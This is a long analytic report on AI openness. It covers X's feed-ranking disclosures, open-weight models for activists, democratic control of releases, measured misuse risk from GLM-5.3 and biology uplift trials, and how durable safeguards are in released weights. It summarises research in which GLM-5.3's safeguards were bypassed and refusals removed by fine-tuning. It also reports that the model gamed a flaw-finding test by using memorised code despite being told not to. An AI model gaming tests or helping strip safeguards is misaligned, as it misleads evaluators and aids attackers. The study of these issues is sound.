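The social network X, formerly Twitter, has gone further than its competitors in publishing the code that ranks news and other posts. It first released code for its For You feed in March 2023. X's owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that the release lacked key settings, the model's weights and the data.

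The settings matter because they affect how X ranks posts in the feed. For each request, X gathers about 1,700 posts, and a model predicts how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a number, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals. X calls these numbers "weights", but "multipliers" is clearer here because they are settings and not part of what the model learned.

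According to a document that accompanied the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A user might have a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative post and a 2% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, the provocative post scores higher, 0.58 to 0.235. If both count 1, the pleasant post scores higher, 0.105 to 0.06. Someone who knows everything about the feed except these multipliers therefore can't tell which kind of post it favours.

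Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of this code that X published in September 2025, about 615,000 lines. They worked backward from the finished feed, tracing each decision to whatever produced it, and found 13 dead ends, where code still in use depended on something X had not released.

| Question about the feed | What the 2025 code showed | What X withheld |
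|---|---|---|
| How old can a ranked post be? | A limit of 48 hours | Nothing |
| Which reactions does X reward? | 30 multipliers, all set to 0.0 | The values in real use |
| Does buying a blue checkmark increase reach? | The ranking model receives the author's paid status | The model, and how much that status counts |
| What counts as spam? | An optional filter that removes posts with a "spam" label from Grok, X's language model | The label's definition and the instructions to Grok |
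| Which posts are "evergreen" and get extra routes to readers? | The extra routes, switched off by default | The criteria |

Outsiders still learned that boosts for authors with a blue checkmark were gone or inactive by 2025. The 2023 code had multiplied these authors' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok, when switched on, labels the political leaning of each post. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and nothing else in the release contradicts that. But X can log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it served to each user, and outsiders cannot see what happens to those logs.

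X had left in old code that the feed no longer used, which could also mislead a careless reader. In that code, 36 references to missing settings looked like further gaps until Bekavac and Mayer checked whether anything still ran them.

Most of what Bekavac and Mayer want X to disclose is information other than weights: the settings in real use, Grok's instructions, definitions of its labels and figures on how accurately it applies them. Definitions matter because a label's name can mislead. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's personal agent, Muse, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

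X has since published a separate set of code, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study. The first version, published in January 2026, disappointed researchers, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the multipliers seemed to be missing again. In May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run.

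On August 13, X released the working multipliers and the code that filters posts, which made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report on Slashdot. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. X also released a tool that day that shows users any labels that might limit the reach of their account or posts, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). This tool is probably more useful than the code to an ordinary user who suspects that X is hiding their posts.

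Which reactions X rewards may be the most important question in the audit. The August release discloses them, but spammers can use that information to decide what to imitate. Bekavac and Mayer accept that fully disclosing moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them, but add that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Apple handles this problem on its AI servers by having each phone check a signed fingerprint of the software. Musk promised in July to open all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties verify that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That verification would add more to accountability than another large code release.

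### Models that activists can run themselves

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a different democratic argument for open models. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy in November 2026, Gladstein imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans end up on a company's servers, where her government can request them and spies or disloyal employees can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Running an open-weight model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

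The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent activists over the past year. Gladstein has seen activists build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down, just by describing to an agent what they wanted.

The dissident needs the weights, software to run them, and agent software, but not the training data. Someone contesting a benefits decision needs almost the opposite. The claim that "democracy needs open AI" is therefore too vague for a developer to use in deciding what to publish.

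Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need. The strongest open models need a server cluster, so many activists would have to rent one or use somebody else's. They would again be trusting a company with their plans, though they could at least choose a host beyond their government's reach.

A downloaded model also carries its maker's political choices. Smith and colleagues mention that users found China's DeepSeek would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Fine-tuning may change this, but few activists know how to do it.

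Authoritarian governments can download the same open weights as activists. Gladstein replies that these governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists have no choice but to use it too. This is convincing for China, which has its own developers, but less so for a poor dictatorship that could not otherwise afford a capable model.

### Public money and institutions

Publishing a model does little for people who can't run it. In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) compare open models to a library with free books but a catalogue so vast that readers have to hire a guide. They want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them, and institutions that answer to the public to maintain them. Several of them belong to the Public AI Network, which promotes this approach. One non-profit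 already pools donated computing to offer free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

Tan and colleagues compare Hugging Face downloads to argue that openness alone isn't enough. In late January 2026, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month, while a comparable Olmo model, from a non-profit that also publishes its data, had about 170,000. An audio model from the non-profit LAION, which had used public supercomputers, reached 14 million. Downloads measure popularity more than public benefit, but the figures suggest that non-profits can compete when somebody provides the computing.

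Sceptics expect public AI projects to be slow, wasteful and open to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern, but reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that governments could get more public benefit from what they already spend on AI.

Tan and colleagues' European examples are less encouraging. Several countries used public computing to train models for their own languages, so none had enough to build a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of processor time, but Tan and colleagues describe the quality of its models to date as unremarkable compared with Qwen or Kimi. The case for public money therefore looks stronger for hosting good models than for training them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that public hosting would also subsidise companies like Meta, because cheaper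 computing makes the products built on those companies' models more valuable.

### Letting the public decide

Public money would make models easier to use, but it would not by itself give people a say in what developers publish. Seger and colleagues argue that giving people this say should take priority over widening access. In their view, wider access is good only if the people it affects want it, so a democratic decision to restrict access should prevail. Societies already restrict some medicines, and countries restrict nuclear weapons by treaty.

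Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people need such a tool, and somebody could use it to design a poison. A public might license a few laboratories to run the tool and require that everyone can get the resulting medicines. That would spread the benefits while keeping the model closed.

Anyone can answer an open public consultation, so the people who care most, or who have the most to gain, dominate it. Seger and colleagues prefer representative deliberation, in which organisers choose participants by lot to match the population and let them question experts before deciding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for judging how democratic such arrangements are, and cites projects by Meta and Anthropic as first steps.

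In 2023 Meta consulted about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for one. Neither company asked people whether it should publish weights or data, so the results are weak evidence of what the public wants opened.

### A workshop on openness

Smith and colleagues did ask about openness, but they asked participants in a two-day workshop they ran, not the general public. Of the 100 people whom the organisers had listed or others had nominated, 75 registered. Forty-one came from universities, 15 from civil society, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. Most lived in the United States.

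After a day of talks, participants worked in groups of seven to nine. They described the world they wanted in ten years, then the actions that might lead there, and then the research needed. The organisers did not seek consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities.

The groups hoped for similar things, including a fairer economy, control over personal data and real decision-making power for communities. They proposed public computing facilities, "public option" AI systems, and purchasing rules that would make openness the norm for systems that governments pay for. Some wanted laws to force companies to open their models.

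Participants disagreed more once they turned to specific actions. One group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some proposals would have protected open developers from legal penalties, and others would have made them liable for foreseeable harm. Smith and colleagues found these conflicts by comparing the groups' notes, so participants may not have argued about them in person.

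The workshop cannot show what most people think, since the organisers chose participants who already knew about open source or the social effects of AI. But if even this group could not agree that openness should be compulsory, the wider public probably would not either.

### Māori speech data

Some communities have already chosen to keep data closed. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people in 2018 to record themselves reading Māori phrases. MIT Technology Review reported that about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for a language that large technology companies had neglected.

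Te Hiku restricts use of the recordings through a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence treats Te Hiku as the guardian of the data, not its owner. People who want to use the data must ask permission, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku is concerned that outside companies would otherwise use the recordings to build products and sell the language back to the people who had kept it alive.

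This arrangement would fail the free software test because it restricts what people can use the data for. It also prevents researchers elsewhere from freely checking or building on the work. Under an open licence, however, the speakers would have had no further say in how the data was used. The restrictive licence protects least against a company that collects Māori speech from the web without asking.

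### Disagreement, delay and borders

A vote may not settle what the public wants. Suppose three groups of voters are choosing whether a developer should publish everything, only the weights, or nothing.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Everything | Weights only | Nothing |
| 33% | Weights only | Nothing | Everything |
| 32% | Nothing | Everything | Weights only |

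The middle group wants a model it can use but fears the release of personal data. The last group would rather publish nothing, but if the weights are released anyway, it wants researchers to have the data as well. In two-way votes, "everything" beats "weights only" by 67 to 33, "weights only" beats "nothing" by 68 to 32, and "nothing" beats "everything" by 65 to 35. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner.

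Parliaments can deadlock too, and few people conclude that companies should therefore make the laws. Seger and colleagues say the aim is a process that people accept as fair, even if they dislike the result. Deliberation might also break the deadlock, for example by showing that the developer could remove the personal data first.

Delay is a more practical problem. No citizens' assembly could recruit its members and hear experts in the twelve days or so that Moonshot waited before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But an assembly could instead set general rules, such as which dangers justify withholding weights, for a regulator to apply to each release. The assembly would have to meet again fairly often, because rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

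The hardest objection is that weights released in one country can be used in all the others. Suppose ten countries each have a developer with the same dangerous model, and each public independently has a 10% chance of approving its release. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Everyone then lives with the result, including the publics that refused. The same problem arises when ten companies decide for themselves, so it is more a reason for international agreements than for leaving the choice to developers. Seger and colleagues suggest that an assembly could draw its members from the whole world, but no world government exists to enforce its decision.

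A decision to withhold a model also affects people in other countries. If American voters chose to keep the best models closed, Gladstein's dissident would lose a tool without having had a vote, and her own government would hardly represent her. Seger and colleagues count constitutional protection for individuals and minorities among democratic methods, but such protections usually don't cover people abroad. A public that takes her interests seriously could still withhold the most dangerous models while making sure that people like her can download a reasonably capable one.

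## How much harm released weights add

Anyone deciding which models are too dangerous to publish, whether a company, a regulator or a citizens' assembly, needs to know how much harm publication would add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that people who warn about open models should demonstrate this marginal risk. They set out six steps for doing so.

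In 2024 there was little evidence to apply those steps to. There is more now, mostly about GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) published in late August 2026. Several groups have since measured how well it hacks, and one of them tested it on a real web browser.

### The six steps, applied to one attack

The browser test concerns the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. During that time, an attacker can work out from the fix which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and others at Epoch AI, a research institute, had GLM-5.3 attempt this against Firefox. Their results fit into the six steps as follows.

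1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how. "AI helps hackers" is too vague to measure. Here, an attacker with little money or skill uses GLM-5.3 to build a web page that steals files from any Firefox user who visits it.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers could already exploit the patch gap, but they needed a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.
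3. List the existing defences. Firefox limits what a web page can reach on the user's computer, and Mozilla sends out updates every week.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12. It failed against Google's Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 trying.
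5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Developers can keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out. Mozilla has also repaired a second, previously unknown flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on.
6. State the assumptions. The team spent over $100,000 on preparation and early tests before it could attack a version for $1,000. It showed that the attack works, not that criminals are using it, and a real attacker would still have to lure people to the page.

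For this threat, there is strong evidence that the release adds ability, but the added harm is still unknown. The fifth step can change the answer a great deal. Suppose 50 groups could exploit the patch gap before the release and 500 could afterwards, and each would carry out one successful attack a year. The release would add 450 attacks a year. If faster updates stopped 80% of all such attacks, the 500 groups would succeed 100 times a year, an increase of only 50.

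The Firefox test is also limited evidence about the harm from downloadable weights, because Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Zhipu, and none of them blocked the work. A closed model with equally lax hosts would have allowed the same attack. Because the weights are published, though, nobody can now prevent this use of GLM-5.3, even if every host tightens its rules.

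Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of the steps. They judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws at the time, but a good deal in making sexual images of people without their consent. The first judgement is out of date. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the open model GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable at developing attack code as its predecessor.

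### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are part of the existing risk, but their owners restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. Much of the added danger from open weights therefore begins when an open model matches one of those abilities. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones.

In September 2026, Mozilla put open models' lag behind closed ones at about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best open model can manage ten-hour tasks, the best closed one can therefore manage tasks of about 17 hours. Mozilla's doubling time for open models is shorter, at 3.9 months.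 If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the calculation is simplified and may not hold that far ahead.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla reports that open models trail closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, or about four months, and that the gap was five points on September 1, 2026. The gap shrinks when someone releases a strong open model and grows again with the next closed one.

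Rankings change just as quickly. On September 1, the top four models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index were closed, and the next four were open. According to Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about fourth by October 25, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But its weights were not yet public, and it was 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. Raschka's estimate of about three months is from December 3.

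For hacking, the lag seems to be similar or somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The Institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

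The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's general ability with that of an older model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Using a single lag figure for all abilities can therefore mislead, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

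### What a few months are worth

Withholding a model helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Less than five months after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable at building attacks.

Whether a delay of that length is useful depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining serious flaws every three months. They will have repaired 60% after four months and 80% after seven, so the longer lag halves the number of flaws left for attackers. If they take two years to repair half, they will have repaired only about 11% after four months. A short delay thus helps much more for a browser that updates every week than for hospital equipment that rarely updates.

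A July 2026 Lawfare article argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has one on their desk. The lag of open models behind closed ones supports the advice to prepare, but doesn't show that delay is pointless, since preparation takes time and part of the lag exists only because the leading companies withhold their weights.

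### Tests of GLM-5.3

Zhipu warned about its own model, GLM-5.3. The company announced it on August 14 and said it had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, but gave selected security partners early access.

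GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 160 gigabytes, roughly a ninth of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. An attacker could run the model privately on a single well-equipped server.

In Anthropic's own tests, published on September 29, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, or 14% (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference of six could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious attackers can do, but acknowledge that it can also help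 defenders.

Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. It completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

| Tester and date | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
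|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, August 2026 | ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Working attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular, October 2026 | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

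The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Zhipu's figures, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported Irregular's. Much of the apparent inconsistency between the results comes from which models GLM-5.3 was compared with. Anthropic compared it with a model from April, while Zhipu and Irregular compared it with stronger ones. GLM-5.3 matched the April model in August, which fits CAISI's September 17 estimate that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI also called it the most capable open-weight model yet for this kind of work.

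Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind, using an Epoch AI index made only from hacking tests. Irregular's results suggest the model is weaker at sustaining a long attack than at writing a single piece of attack code, as the UK Institute found with GLM-5.2. A reader who saw only Anthropic's 50 and 56 would overestimate how close GLM-5.3 was to the best closed models in the autumn.

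Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But groups that don't sell rival models found similar results for the safeguards. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Epoch AI encountered no refusals during its work on Firefox. These results seem to conflict with Zhipu's promise, reported by Baptista and Chen, to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users.

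Irregular also found a flaw in this kind of testing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed. It also did this repeatedly in separate tests that forbade it. The problem makes models look better at finding unknown flaws than they are, though it may not distort comparisons much, because closed models also remember code. The Firefox experiment is less susceptible, because Mozilla released those versions after Zhipu had published the weights.

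### Lambert's argument and "Black October"

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on October 6 that the warnings had not come true. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". That release would have led to more security incidents, Lambert argued, but they would have been an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a new kind of danger. Lambert thought that people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction that would probably be proved wrong.

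Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. People began calling the month "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. On October 29, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

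Lambert (2026) reconsidered the next day in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely standing by the earlier post but admitting to being nervous about it and not being a security expert. "Fine" no longer seemed the right word for what was coming, which Lambert now described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. On the Firefox attack, Lambert pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step, since a criminal must also set up a website and get people to visit it.

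The revision is reasonable, but neither version is based on much evidence about open weights. The first relied on the absence of reported attacks, and the second was a response to disclosures that may have had nothing to do with GLM-5.3.

### What can be traced to open weights

Tests can show what a set of weights can do, but it is much harder to show that the weights caused a particular attack.

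A disclosed flaw is one that somebody has reported, often so that the developer can fix it. A rise in disclosures may mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit, or that defenders are working through a backlog of existing flaws. Both open and closed models improved during 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI were giving defenders tools to search for flaws. Lambert does not identify which disclosures in the October wave, if any, came from open-weight models. The Binance case is weak evidence too, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed.

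Attacks that use released weights are also hard to trace. The owner of a closed model has records of who used it and for what, and Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude to break into networks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to run similar operations with private models, managing teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, and no company would have records of what they did. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which investigators traced to two closed OpenAI models, fits that pattern but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

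This weakens Lambert's first argument. Suppose that attackers used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious break-ins during its first five weeks, and that investigators can publicly identify the model in only 5% of cases. The chance that they would identify it in none of the 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so five weeks without a report would not be surprising. With 200 such break-ins, the chance of no reports would be almost zero, so the lack of reports does count against the most alarming predictions.

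GLM-5.3 appears to have made some attacks cheaper and possible for more people. No public evidence shows that it has caused a disaster, but a moderate rise in crime could have gone unnoticed.

### Biological misuse

In biology, researchers can't wait for incidents to show how much harm released weights add, so the best evidence comes from experiments. The most realistic is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant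 was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even that difference could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

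Results from written tests are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. But the laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a novice could make a weapon, because knowing what to do evidently doesn't give someone the practical skill to do it. Its results are fairly reassuring about models of that generation.

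The two studies are less informative about open weights in late 2026. Participants used models from mid-2025. Open models lag by about four months, so ones with similar general ability could probably be downloaded by the end of that year, and open models have improved a lot since then. Neither study compared an open model with a closed one. OpenAI made that comparison in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, but it scored the model's answers and did not test novices in a laboratory.

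The trial was also too small to rule out a serious effect. If AI doubled the share of novices who finished, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a study would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even a doubling from a low starting point would matter for a disease that could spread around the world.

### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful missing experiment is a trial with human attackers. Researchers could divide people of modest hacking skill into four groups and have them attack the same simulated networks. One group would have ordinary tools, another a closed model with its safeguards on, another the best older open model, and the last a new open model with its safeguards removed. The marginal risk of the new release would be how much the last group outperformed the best of the other three. The networks would need staff defending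 them, which the UK Institute's simulations lack.

Outside the laboratory, investigators could record how soon attackers exploit each flaw after its fix is published. If open weights are making the patch gap more dangerous, attacks should increase after a strong open-weight model is released, and increase most for programs whose users wait longest for updates. Comparing programs that are updated slowly with those updated quickly would help separate this effect from a general rise in crime. But closed models could produce the same pattern, so companies that respond to break-ins would also need to report, in a standard form, which model the attacker used and how they know. They should include the cases in which they cannot tell, because the number of cases with an identified model is hard to interpret without the total number of cases.

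For biology, somebody would have to repeat the laboratory trial with several hundred people and current models, including an open model trained not to refuse. They would also have to publish faster than Hong and colleagues, who finished their experiments in August 2025 and published in February 2026. An open model can catch up with the closed ones in less time than that.

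## Whether safeguards can survive release

Releasing a model's weights would add much less harm if its safeguards against misuse kept working on other people's computers. A developer could then publish a capable model without its most dangerous abilities, and much of the conflict between security and openness would disappear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open powerful models only as far as they can demonstrate safety. Under that rule, such safeguards would let developers publish much more.

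### Protection outside and inside the weights

A downloaded model lacks the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted one. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can trivially disable it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

A copy of a model's weights keeps the model's trained refusals and the gaps in its knowledge, but further training can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

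Refusal training is fragile because it changes only how a model uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it that material first.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Some models' training data included biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, and others' did not. To measure the effect safely, they used a public test of harmless questions on closely related subjects.

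The filter O'Brien and colleagues built has two steps. A program first accepts every document that contains fewer than two technical terms from a list. More than 91% of documents pass this step. A small language model then reads the rest and separates hazardous material from ordinary biology. Advice to cover your cough, for example, may mention pathogens without being dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For the main stage of training, they skipped the second step and deleted every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the total, because they would rather lose harmless text than miss something dangerous.

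The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of the hazard test, and they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best methods applied to finished models withstood. Training on unrelated text did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those methods.

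The protection failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics prevented this. But no defence withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.

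This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could read it without the model's help. That only partly answers the concern, since a model might explain a document its user could not follow. But human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so a model with little knowledge of biology may also be worse at searching for it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

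### The cost of restoring what is missing

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier methods, but it is still cheap to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a data-centre chip, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour.

Getting the right data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used cost their makers over $200,000, and they expect hazardous material to be harder to assemble. But only the first successful attacker needs the data, because that attacker can share the modified weights with everyone else. If 1,000 groups try to restore the missing ability and each independently has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

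The obstacle disappears if the data is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models. These models learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. This made the models, especially the largest, worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. Even for the largest, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing.

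The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open biology models already in use, left many viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or the sensitive data. They measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so their results do not show how dangerous a restored model would be.

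### Making weights resist change

Other researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain, for example by simulating attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. One likely reason is that the developers trained against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

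O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false facts about hazardous biology. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Methods applied during the original training look more promising. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing to only about one-thirtieth.

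The researchers also tested the objection that a model must understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it. After refusal training, the model trained on data with only medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. How a developer filters training data can therefore affect how well other safeguards work.

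*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with occasional training steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion weights, restoring performance on such text took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone. This was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model.

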